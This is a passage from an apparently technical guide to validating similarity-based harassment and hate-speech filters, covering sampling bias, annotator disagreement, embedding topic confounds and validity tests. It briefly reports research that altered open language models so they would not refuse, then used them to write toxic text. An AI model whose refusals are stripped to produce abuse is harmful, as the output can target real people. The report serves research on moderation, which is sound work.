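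Indices and certificates both start from the examples, so they can't reveal which rows are missing from a blueprint. One way to find those rows is to ask people who might experience the harm. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, did this for erasure, a harm in which speech denies or flattens the differences between social groups in a way that disempowers some of them. Earlier researchers had defined erasure and written a taxonomy of 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering.

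The team held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants. Participants described their own experiences and proposed definitions before seeing the official one. They then wrote examples, sorted statements into "erasure", "harmful but not erasure" and "not harmful", discussed the taxonomy, and worked through longer scenarios.

Their understanding largely matched the definition, but they described four things that it left out or represented poorly.

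- Controlling the narrative, by omitting or compressing information until a misleading picture remains.
- Patterns across many outputs. One story about a heterosexual couple erases nobody, but a participant said that making the same assumption after 100 prompts would.
- Failing to credit a culture for what it created, as when a company sells Mahjong as its own invention.
- Labels such as "conspiracy theorist" that dismiss a person without a hearing.

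The researchers don't accept all four without question. They propose adding the failure to credit cultures to the taxonomy, but point out that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" refer to political positions, not marginalised groups.

Participants' own examples also had gaps. They included none for six of the experts' 12 patterns, among them calls to exclude a group, although participants agreed that these were erasure once they saw the list. The experts' taxonomy lacked some of what participants described, so a blueprint based on either group alone would have been incomplete. This is a good argument for involving both.

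The order of the activities also matters, because participants who saw the taxonomy tended to say that it looked reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend holding it back at first and then asking directly what is missing. For the harassment filter, the platform could ask people who have experienced harassment to describe it before showing them the 12 cells. They might well mention group campaigns, or messages that are harmless individually but frightening when forty arrive in a day. A blueprint made up of single messages has no cell for the second kind, just as the taxonomy of erasure had no category for patterns across outputs.

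The study has limits. Most participants were between 25 and 34, the group leaned politically liberal, and all the workshops took place in one city. The team also did not build a measure from the revised definition, so nobody yet knows whether the workshops would make a classifier more valid.

### When the judges disagree

One objection is that experts disagree about harm, so a panel's ratings only reflect who was on it. Disagreement is common. Among the datasets that Onuoha and colleagues audited, Cohen's kappa and similar measures of agreement ranged from 0.75 for Hausa posts in one collection to 0.13 for Kenyan posts in another. Local fact-checkers had been recruited for the collection with the lowest figure, and the work on it was documented unusually carefully.

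Onuoha and colleagues take such low agreement as evidence about the categories. If trained local people can't agree whether a passage is "derogatory", "exclusionary" or "dangerous", the distinctions between those labels probably aren't ones those people share. That seems a reasonable first guess, but the audit didn't test it, and kappa can also be low because one category is much more common than the rest. In another Swahili collection, agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.55 over successive rounds of labelling, so some disagreement can be reduced.

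People who disagree about individual messages may still agree about what belongs in the blueprint. For example, a panel could agree unanimously that it should include coded threats but split evenly over whether a coffin emoji is a coded threat. Their agreement that coded threats belong in the blueprint is enough to show that the list of phrases has a gap.

Lawshe's ratio works badly for a divided panel, because an even split gets the score expected from random voting. Suppose five people who have been stalked and five moderators rate the message "I waited outside your office again, I love seeing you smile". If all five in the first group call it essential and none of the moderators do, the ratio is 0.00 and the platform would discard the phrase, even though coin tosses would produce that exact division only once in 1,024 times. Reporting each group's votes separately would show that the two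 groups understand the message differently. The platform would then have to decide, and say publicly, whose understanding its filter should follow.

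## How the way examples are chosen biases the filter

Someone on the fictional platform's staff thought up its five phrases. A colleague would have thought of five others, and a search through last year's complaints would have turned up another five, so the platform could easily have ended up with a different filter. Some of that variation is luck, and the rest is anchor selection bias, which is systematic error caused by how people find or choose the examples.

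Every common source of exemplars favours some kinds of harassment over others.

| Source | What it favours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff intuition | Abuse that staff have met or can easily imagine | Abuse aimed at people unlike them |
| Earlier word lists | Expressions that suited an older project | New and local expressions |
| Keyword searches | The words searched for, and the topics they come up in | Abuse in other words |
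| User reports | Abuse that recipients recognise and bother to report | Abuse that recipients are afraid to report |
| Past enforcement | Whatever earlier filters and moderators acted on | Whatever they overlooked |
| Language models | Typical, explicit abuse | Unusual or coded abuse |
| Cluster centres | Kinds of message that are common in the data | Rare kinds |

The rows on staff intuition and user reports rest mostly on common sense, but the others have at least some evidence behind them. A widely used collection of 160,000 Wikipedia comments illustrates two of them. Its makers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, because a random sample contained too little abuse. The collection therefore favours the kinds of abuse that get people blocked.

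Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, used software to sort these comments into 20 topics. Eleven topics, containing 54 percent of the comments, were mostly about Wikipedia matters such as links, copyright and page layout. An operator who took one exemplar from the centre of each topic would get 11 about running an encyclopedia. The smallest topic, where the abuse mostly targeted gay people, held 0.3 percent of the comments. An operator who picked exemplars in proportion to topic size would need more than 300 exemplars to expect one from that topic. Class-RAG's developers partly avoided this problem by clustering separately within each harmful concept.

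### When a filter's catches become its next examples

Blocked messages are an easy source of examples because the filter has already found them, but they include only the kinds of harassment it could already detect. Suppose again that the filter catches 95 percent of explicit harassment, 50 percent of implied harassment and 10 percent of coded harassment.

| | Share of all harassment | Share of the filter's catches |
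|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56% | 76% |
| Implied | 30% | 22% |
| Coded | 14% | 2% |

If the platform draws 50 new exemplars at random from these caught messages, it can expect 38 explicit ones, 11 implied and one coded. Adding them to the list will probably improve the filter most on explicit messages, which skews the next batch further toward them. An operator who looks only at blocked messages won't notice the skew, because each new exemplar may be a valid example of harassment.

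Mistakes can also spread this way. If the filter wrongly blocks "I know where your new flat is" and the platform adds that message to the list without review, the filter will start comparing new messages with it. The filter may then block other messages about moving house that were previously too different from the original five phrases to be blocked.

The closest evidence comes from *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021), which found that labelling only the tweets that existing classifiers scored highest produced less varied hate speech than exists online. Dataset builders sometimes create a similar loop by hand. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a common method in which researchers label an initial sample, then use keywords or user names from it to find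 more.

The platform can weaken the loop by having people read some of the messages the filter let through, but they have to read many to find a few harassing ones. In the example with 10,000 messages, the filter let through 9,820, of which 80 were harassing. A moderator who read a random 1,000 of the messages let through would find about eight harassing ones.

### "Bad Seeds"

Antoniak and Mimno's *Bad Seeds* (2021), a paper on social bias in text, is the most detailed study of how people choose such lists. In this research, as in Bommasani and Liang's measure, a list of seed words represents a group, such as "she" and "daughter" for women. Antoniak and Mimno gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers and traced where the sets came from.

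Seven of the papers took seeds from the texts under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed seeds from psychology and other social sciences. Five used hand-picked seeds, three adapted dictionaries and similar resources, two used crowdworkers, and two used population statistics. Some papers used several sources. Antoniak and Mimno don't recommend any one source. Hand-picked seeds can be precise but depend on researchers noticing their own prejudices, and a reused list may contain words that are rare or mean something else in the new texts.

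Some lists contained the prejudices that researchers wanted to measure. A crowdsourced list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled", which would inflate the score of any group that people often describe as heavy or old. A list for domestic work included "mom", which builds in an association with women. Other lists reduced a complicated category, such as race, to something easy to count, such as surnames. The surname lists for Black and white Americans both included Harris and Robinson, and the two lists scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a measure could separate them. Results could also depend on features unrelated to prejudice, such as how common the words were, their part of speech, and their number and order in the list.

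Antoniak and Mimno tested the lists on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and Goodreads book reviews. For each collection, they trained embedding models on 20 resampled versions to distinguish the effect of the seeds from chance. In one test, they imagined a scholar checking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They took six published seed lists for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography. The genres looked similar with some lists and quite different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

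One of the six lists consists of jobs such as nanny and hairdresser, so the results vary partly because the lists define different concepts. But all six are labeled "female", and a scholar who trusted the label could have used any of them.

Another test paired words, such as "man" with "woman", and looked for a direction common to the differences within the pairs. Shuffling the pairs made the gender direction much less clear. For words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the direction from the intended pairs.

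Four researchers at the University of Amsterdam later repeated the analysis (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*). They had to write the code from scratch because the original wasn't public. They confirmed the inventory of sources, the variation among the lists for women and the effect of shuffling, but couldn't reproduce the vocabulary sizes. For example, they counted 228,318 distinct words in the Wikipedia articles, compared with 546,828 in the original paper.

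Antoniak and Mimno found that the more similar two seed lists were, the less clearly the method could separate them in the Wikipedia articles. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend in the Wikipedia and newspaper articles, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed.

The reproduction used the same seed lists and texts, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show that the findings extend to other material. Neither study tested a safety filter. The closest comparison is the Bluesky experiment, in which the choice of past decisions strongly affected the false-positive rate.

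### What keyword searches did to abuse datasets

Abusive posts are rare, so people who build datasets often search for words that abusers use. Several studies between 2019 and 2022 showed how this affects classifiers. The classifiers in those studies are now mostly of historical interest, but people still use keyword searches.

The best-known case is a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Their search brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the collection. A classifier they trained on it flagged 70 percent of 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5 percent of the 500 were abusive. The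 collection also drew on very few people, and a single account had written 99 percent of the racist tweets.

Testing the classifier on tweets from the same collection hid the problem, because those tweets had the same bias. The classifier's F1 was 80.5 percent on that collection but only 53 to 62 percent on five others. Classifiers trained on two collections that had started from random samples scored about 85 percent on each other's data.

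Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko showed that harmless examples can also make a classifier less accurate. Their classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, recognised 94 percent of generally abusive tweets but only 35 percent of racist ones and 26 percent of sexist ones. The Wikipedia labels covered toxicity in general, which explains part of the gap. But removing the harmless comments about Wikipedia itself from the training data raised the figures for racist and sexist tweets to 40 and 30 percent, and slightly reduced false alarms. Poorly chosen safe examples could similarly make a nearest-neighbour filter less accurate.

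*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) reports, from a review of earlier experiments, that F1 usually drops by 20 to 40 points between one dataset and another. It also reports that 22 of 1,430 abusive posts (2 percent) in a dataset built by keyword search contained no slur or swear word, compared with 2,163 of 2,927 (74 percent) in another dataset. The two datasets used different labelling rules, but someone who picked examples from the first would hardly ever see implied abuse.

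The sampling method isn't always the main cause, however. The datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differed in source website as well as sampling method. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two influences by applying both sampling methods to the same sources. Changing the source affected F1 for abuse more than changing the method did. On Wikipedia comments, F1 was 65.6 percent with random samples and 52.0 percent with samples chosen by topic. On comments from news sites, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9 percent.

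### Pooling examples from many classifiers

Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar problem, since only a few documents in millions are relevant to a query. For decades they have used pooling, in which several search programs each select documents and people judge only those.

Rahman and colleagues adapted pooling to hate speech. They trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets and ran them all on a large random sample of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold. People then labelled a random selection from the pool, which gave less obvious candidates a better chance of being labelled than taking only the top scores.

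About 14 percent of the labelled tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a known hate word, the method found 14.6 hateful tweets that did not. The figure was 10.4 for an earlier dataset that combined keywords with random sampling, and it is zero by definition for a dataset made only by searching for those words.

The gain is modest, and part of it depends on doubtful labels. One of the published examples of hate without hate words is a joke that only Republicans could hold all three branches of government and still get nothing done. Agreement between annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.16. Pooling also misses what the older datasets miss, because annotators never see a tweet that none of the classifiers recognises.

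Builders of later datasets have also combined search methods. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition on detecting sexism, used a mix on the grounds that a single method makes bias more likely.

### Newer evidence on sampling

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022 to see what existing datasets leave out. The tweets form 12 samples, one for each of eight languages and four countries. Existing classifiers had a mean area under the precision-recall curve of 87.2 percent on HateCheck's functional tests, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

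The last drop overstates the effect of biased examples, because a classifier that guessed at random would score about as high as the share of hateful posts, which was only 0.7 percent that day and is far higher in most academic datasets. Comparing the 12 samples is more informative. Classifiers did better where the groups that academic datasets focus on matched the groups that people attacked, with a correlation of 0.76, although with only 12 samples the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.33 and 0.93. The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. These results suggest that choosing representative examples matters more than collecting many.

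Two papers from 2025 describe similar mismatches. *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of hate speech datasets, cites evidence that the United States and Britain remain overrepresented, and argues that a dataset's validity depends on how well it fits its purpose. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* found a strong skew towards racism in its data. Its classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration and miss hateful ones about the American right.

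The latest study, *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), compares keyword and random samples of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the keyword samples, 66 percent of comments referred to gender, compared with about 30 percent in the random samples. The keywords may also have raised the share of hostile comments. Among gender-related comments whose stance the annotators agreed on, 18 percent were negative in the random samples, compared with 46 percent in the whole dataset, about half of which came from keyword searches.

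However, the trained classifiers recognised references to gender as well in the random samples as in the full dataset. This is good evidence that keyword searches don't have to ruin classifiers, although nearly half of their training data came from random samples, and the task was to recognise a topic, which is easier than judging harm.

### Exemplars written by language models

Koch and colleagues used Grok 4, a language model, to expand their keyword lists, and then had local reviewers correct them. Only 776 of the 1,530 final entries appeared in the comments they had collected. In Kenya, 137 of 366 did. A list can therefore look rich and local even though people rarely use much of it.

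Whole messages written by models have a similar problem. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered several open models so that they wouldn't refuse, and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. They then trained another model on the results to turn rude text into polite text. Its overall score was 5 to 11 percent lower than with training sentences written by people when the altered models had started from the same neutral sentences. The score was 25 to 33 percent lower when they had started from negative film reviews, partly because adding insults to the reviews often changed their meaning.

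The models' versions were very repetitive. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The number of distinct insults differed less, with 390 in the human data and between 293 and 386 in the models' versions. The prompt also called for added profanity, which may explain some of the repetition. A prompt for harassment without swearing might produce a different set of clichés.

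Unaltered models can be biased in the other direction. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 often avoided writing openly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it. But synthetic examples made with a method that steers generation towards toxic content worked about as well as real ones when real ones were scarce. Newer models may write more varied abuse than the ones in these studies.

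At a minimum, an operator who uses generated examples should compare them with real messages. A model may generate fifty insults containing swear words but no message like "New number, same me".

### How much the score depends on the phrases

Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing a list with alternative lists. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, can quantify the result. It treats the questions on a test as a sample from all the questions the examiner could have asked, and estimates how much the scores depend on that sample. A filter's exemplars can likewise count as a sample from all the phrases the platform would accept as examples of harassment. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

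Under the averaging rule, similarities vary for three reasons. Some messages are closer than others to harassing phrases in general, which is the variation that the filter needs (σ²_text). Some anchors are closer than others to messages in general, perhaps because they are short and bland (σ²_anchor). And some messages happen to be close to particular anchors (σ²_residual, which also includes random error). If the filter averages over *n* anchors, the share of variance that comes from the messages themselves is

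Φ = σ²_text / (σ²_text + (σ²_anchor + σ²_residual) / *n*)

The platform could estimate the variances by scoring a few hundred messages against a few dozen candidate phrases, in a table with one row per message and one column per phrase. The variance that remains after removing row and column averages is σ²_residual. Subtracting σ²_residual divided by the number of columns from the variance of the row averages gives σ²_text. The same calculation on the column averages, dividing by the number of rows instead, gives σ²_anchor.

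Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03. With one anchor, Φ is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.50, so half the variance in scores comes from the choice of phrase. With five anchors, Φ rises to 0.04 / 0.048 = 0.83. Reaching 0.90 requires nine anchors.

Even at 0.83, the score still depends heavily on which phrases are chosen. With five anchors, the standard deviation from this choice is √(0.04 / 5) = 0.09. A message with an average similarity of 0.50 to the whole domain could therefore easily score 0.41 with one list and 0.59 with another. At the threshold of 0.55 required earlier for the averaging rule, the filter would block the message with the second list but not with the first.

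### Redrawing the whole list

The formula doesn't work for the highest-similarity rule, which many filters use. Averaging lets the quirks of individual anchors cancel out, so the error shrinks as *n* grows. Taking the highest similarity preserves the most extreme quirk, and a longer list raises the scores. Suppose a message's similarity to one in ten acceptable phrases is above the threshold. A random list of five phrases then has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of blocking the message, and a list of 20 has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

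For this rule, the platform should redraw whole lists and count how many decisions change. It could collect 200 acceptable phrases, draw 100 lists of five at random, and run the same test messages through the filter with each list. The collection must also include phrases from outside the current list. Antoniak and Mimno point out that the permutation tests common in bias research ignore seeds that nobody selected.

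Suppose that out of 1,000 test messages, 40 are blocked by every list, 900 by none, and each of the other 60 by half the lists. Two lists will then disagree on about 30 messages, so they agree on 97 percent. But each list blocks about 70 messages, and another list would let about 15 of those through. About a fifth of the filter's blocks therefore depend on which phrases the platform drew, and the platform should report that figure along with the 97 percent.

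The test needs only the filter's decisions, not its similarity scores, so customers of Amazon Bedrock could run it too.

Stable results from one source don't rule out bias in the source or show that the choice of examples hardly matters. Razo and Kübler drew three random samples of 20,000 comments from the same Wikipedia collection, and F1 for abuse ranged only from 64.6 to 66.6 percent. Choosing comments by topic from that collection lowered F1 to 52.0 percent.

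The arithmetic is simple for the averaging rule. If phrases from one source give a message a score that is too low by *b* on average, the expected squared error is

*b*² + (σ²_anchor + σ²_residual) / *n*

With *b* = 0.1 and the variances above, this is 0.018 for five anchors and 0.0104 for 100. The extra anchors remove nearly all the random error but not the 0.01 that comes from the source.

The platform should also compare lists from different sources, such as staff suggestions, user reports and messages found by random sampling. If the filter's decisions differ much more between lists from different sources than between lists from the same source, the choice of source matters more than chance. This comparison can still miss harassment that no source contains. Reading random messages avoids that problem in principle, but it can take a lot of work. Tonneau and colleagues had people label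 20,000 random tweets for Kenya and found 31 hateful ones.

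## Whether similarity to an example measures harm or only topic

"I know where you live" is both a threat and a sentence about someone's home. A new message can get a higher similarity score because it is threatening or just because it is about homes. Choosing examples more carefully doesn't solve this, because every harmful example also has a topic.

### How topic can outweigh harm

Suppose an embedding had two separate parts, a number *c* for how harmful the text is and a list **z** for everything else, mainly its topic. The cosine similarity between a message *x* and an anchor *a* would then be

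cos = (*c*ₓ*c*ₐ + **z**ₓ · **z**ₐ) / (√(*c*ₓ² + |**z**ₓ|²) × √(*c*ₐ² + |**z**ₐ|²))

The numerator adds the harm part to the topic part, so the part with the larger numbers largely determines the result. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to criticise researchers who measure social concepts such as novelty by the cosine similarity of texts. The criticism applies equally to filters.

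In the example below, *c* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and **z** has one number for homes and one for work. The anchor is a threat about someone's home, with *c* = 1 and **z** = (3, 0).

| Message | *c* | **z** | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about homes | 1 | (3, 0) | 10 / (√10 × √10) | 1.00 |
| Harmless, about homes | 0 | (3, 0) | 9 / (3 × √10) | 0.95 |
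| Harmful, about work | 1 | (0, 3) | 1 / (√10 × √10) | 0.10 |
| Harmless, about work | 0 | (0, 3) | 0 / (3 × √10) | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the filter blocks the harmless message about homes and lets through the threat about work because of the size of the topic part. If **z** has length *t* in every text, the harmless message scores *t* / √(1 + *t*²) and the threat about work scores 1 / (1 + *t*²). The threat scores higher only if *t* is below about 0.79, so the harm part of the embedding would have to be larger than the topic part. That seems unlikely in a general-purpose embedding model, which is built mainly to place texts about the same thing close together.

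A threshold of 0.97 would separate the two messages about homes, but the filter would then need a harmful anchor for every topic. Adding a safe anchor on the same topic works better. If the platform adds one with *c* = 0 and **z** = (3, 0), the harmless message about homes has a similarity of 1.00 to the safe anchor and 0.95 to the unsafe one, while the threat about homes has similarities of 0.95 and 1.00. Topic contributes equally to both comparisons, so the similarities differ only because of harm. In this simplified example, the same two anchors also identify the threat about work, which has a similarity of 0.10 to the unsafe anchor and 0 to the safe one.

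Real embeddings don't separate harm from topic as neatly as the example does. No known block of numbers in them represents harm, and harm and topic aren't independent, since a death threat is partly about death. The example therefore shows how similarity can fail to measure harm, but not how often it does. Kadadekar's near-chance results in telling safe from unsafe answers to the same prompts give some idea of the frequency.

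### Why an embedding may have no harm dimension

Li and colleagues also argue that a model trained on text without labels can't be relied on to separate *c* from **z**. Their proof assumes that a process *G* turns hidden factors **h** = (*c*, **z**) into texts, and that these factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so their distribution is the same in every direction.

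Rotating the factors gives **h**′ = *R***h**, which has the same distribution as **h**. A process *G*′ that undoes the rotation and then applies *G* produces the same texts with the same probabilities, so a training method that only maximizes the probability of the observed texts does not favor the original factors over the rotated ones.

The rotated factors can mix harm with topic. If *c* measures harm and a single number *z* measures topic, a 45-degree rotation can make the first factor (*c* + *z*) / √2. A harmless text with *c* = 0 and *z* = 2 and a harmful one with *c* = 2 and *z* = 0 both get 1.41, so anyone who used that factor to measure harm would rate them equally harmful.

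This proof describes an idealised model. Harm and topic are hardly independent in real text, and developers often train sentence-embedding models on pairs of related texts, which gives them information that the proof assumes they lack. The proof also can't explain why cosine similarity fails in the table, because rotating both embeddings leaves the angle between them unchanged. Li and colleagues treat that failure as a separate problem called target mismatch, in which the formula compares whole embeddings when it should compare only their harm parts. They add that cosine similarity might not be the right measure even if the harm parts were perfectly isolated.

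Training an encoder on harm labels removes a central assumption of the proof. The rotated factors would usually predict the labels less well than *c* does, so training now favors *c*. But labels can only separate harm from another feature if the two vary independently in the training data.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this with dialect in *Not Safe for All*. They retrained a small text classifier on image-generator prompts, varying the mix of Standard American English and five other varieties of English. When they used only Standard English, the false-positive rate for the other varieties differed from the Standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. With equal amounts of each variety, the gap disappeared. It also fell to about 0.1 points when only 1 percent of the training prompts, or roughly 40, were in the other varieties.

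The task was easy, though. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the classifier could have learned to tell the sources apart, and its accuracy of almost 100 percent makes this more likely. The experiment is good evidence that labels can remove an unwanted association, but it doesn't show that forty examples would be enough on a real platform.

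### Five validity cards

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who measures a concept with embeddings should first define it, list what else might affect the score, and collect examples that are high, low and borderline on the concept. The evidence is then recorded on up to five "validity cards". The last column of the table below shows the cards applied to the fictional harassment filter.

| Card | What it reports | For the harassment filter |
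|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability | Whether the score survives small, defensible changes of method | Rescore messages with a similar embedding model |
| 2. Convergent validity | Agreement with an independent measure of the same concept | Compare scores with trained raters' judgments |
| 3. Discriminant and incremental validity | Whether topic, style or length explains the score, and what the score adds to them | Predict the score from those features, then see if it improves predictions of the raters' judgments |
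| 4. Known groups | Whether the score separates groups that should differ | Compare confirmed harassment with ordinary messages |
| 5. Criterion evidence | Whether the score predicts outcomes it should, and none that it shouldn't | Check whether recipients block high-scoring senders |

Li and colleagues regard stability as a prerequisite and the third card as the most informative about embeddings. They tried both on GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled with emotions, using a gratitude score.

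For the stability card, the score was calculated in eight ways that differed in the embedding model, the method of combining word embeddings, and the treatment of capitals and punctuation. Agreement between the versions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, which is good by the usual standards.

For the third card, length and style explained 2.5 percent of the variation in the gratitude score, and topic explained 77.6 percent. Predicting the human labels from these features alone gave an AUC of 0.9658, which is the chance that a random grateful comment ranks above a random other comment. Adding the gratitude score raised the AUC to 0.9831, removing about half of the remaining ranking errors.

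The 77.6 percent is hard to interpret because the topic measure was a summary of the words in each comment, so it could include "thanks", which is part of how people express gratitude. A similar measure for the harassment filter would count "pathetic" as a topic, and the filter would appear more contaminated as it got better at detecting insults. The platform could avoid this by having people label topics such as housing, work and sport. The gratitude score was also the probability of a gratitude label rather than a cosine similarity, so the example is little evidence about a filter that only compares embeddings. However, one of the false positives began "Yeah thank you" and then called the recipient ungrateful, which suggests that the score relied heavily on the words.

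Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts, including two on online hate.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Expert review or examples | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
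| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Causal methods to rule out other explanations | 0 | 14 | 3 |

None of the 17 papers fully showed that its measure was distinct from features such as topic and length, although most reported reliability. The pattern is plausible, but the exact counts depend on Li and colleagues' judgments. They don't report how well independent raters agreed, and suggest that future reviews measure this. Several of the papers also present labelled datasets and classifiers, so the review isn't specifically a survey of cosine measures.

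### Comparing traits and methods

The second and third cards draw on the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends the same approach for metrics that grade computer-generated text. No one appears to have published such a matrix for a safety filter, so the example below uses invented numbers.

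The platform wants to know whether its harassment score actually measures talk about violence, which also occurs in news, films and games. It writes five phrases for violence as a topic and computes similarities to them in the same way. People then rate 500 messages for harassment and violence. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Harassment, similarity | Violence, similarity | Harassment, people | Violence, people |
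|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, similarity | (0.98) | | | |
| Violence, similarity | 0.75 | (0.98) | | |
| Harassment, people | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Violence, people | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

The harassment score correlates 0.50 with people's harassment ratings, and a vendor could report that figure alone as good convergent evidence. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which assesses measures of physical strain at work, lists Campbell and Fiske's further rules. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits do, whether the different traits are measured by the same method or by different ones.

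This filter fails both rules. Its harassment score correlates more strongly with people's violence ratings (0.55) than with their harassment ratings (0.50). It correlates even more strongly with the filter's similarity score for violence (0.75), perhaps because both scores respond to style or length. People's ratings of harassment and violence correlate at only 0.40, so the overlap between the two concepts doesn't explain the 0.75.

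These further comparisons matter in practice. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the rules to 360 comparisons of personality measures for language models that simulate users. In 99 percent of the comparisons, two measures of the same trait correlated significantly above zero, but only 68 percent met all the rules.

The rules set no limit on how strongly related concepts may correlate. Harassment and violence overlap in reality. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers have no principled cut-off when they check whether a measure predicts outcomes of one construct better than those of another. The platform therefore has to state in advance how much overlap it expects.

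Separate studies show that filters' scores can be poor measures of related concepts. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) found that toxicity scores barely separated stigmatising texts from others, with an AUC of 0.60. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers studied hate speech using the toxicity score from Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation service. Toxicity covers rudeness of any kind, so the hate speech studies may have measured the wrong thing even where Perspective worked as intended.

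### Known groups and minimal pairs

For a known-groups test, the platform could compare the scores of messages that moderators have confirmed as harassment with the scores of ordinary messages. Suppose the averages are 0.70 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. The difference is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.15 = 1.33 standard deviations, which is very large.

That result could still come from topic if the ordinary messages are mostly about football. The platform should repeat the test with harmless messages on the same topics as its five phrases, which are homes, photos and replying to messages. If these harmless messages average 0.65, the difference shrinks to 0.33 standard deviations, and most of the original result came from topic.

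Minimal pairs control topic more tightly, because the tester changes one thing and leaves the rest of the message alone.

| Edit | Before | After | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the harm, keep the topic | "I know where you live, so watch out" | "I know where you live, so I'll bring your keys" | Fall |
| Keep the harm, change the topic | "I know where you live, so watch out" | "I know where you work, so watch out" | Stay about the same |

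In the simplified example with two topics, removing the harm lowers the similarity from 1.00 to 0.95, while changing the topic lowers it from 1.00 to 0.10. A score that measures harm would fall sharply when the harm is removed and change little when only the topic changes. The platform could write a hundred pairs of texts that differ only in harm and a hundred that differ only in topic, then compare the average changes in score. It needs both kinds because a filter that blocks everything would correctly keep blocking harmful texts when the topic changes, but would also block texts with the harm removed.

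Swapping the group a sentence mentions is a common form of the second edit. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) treats it as a test of measurement invariance, which requires a score to relate to the underlying concept in the same way for every group. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) included such swaps in a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to detect hate speech. In one test of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

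Removing the harm is harder to test at scale. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) used harmless sentences from HateCheck that resemble hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and hateful ones that contain no slurs or swear words. These are the results for English.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hate without slurs missed | AUC |
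|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

A simple keyword list flagged 52.7 percent of the look-alikes and missed 60.7 percent of the hate. Individual human annotators, who gave only yes-or-no answers, scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. Across eleven languages, the five systems fell clearly short of native-speaking annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

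However, these sentences aren't matched pairs, and the guard models are meant to judge requests to chatbots, not posts about social groups. Sabadin and colleagues all have roles at a company that sells a different approach to moderation, which they disclose. They ran public models on public tests, so others can repeat the work.

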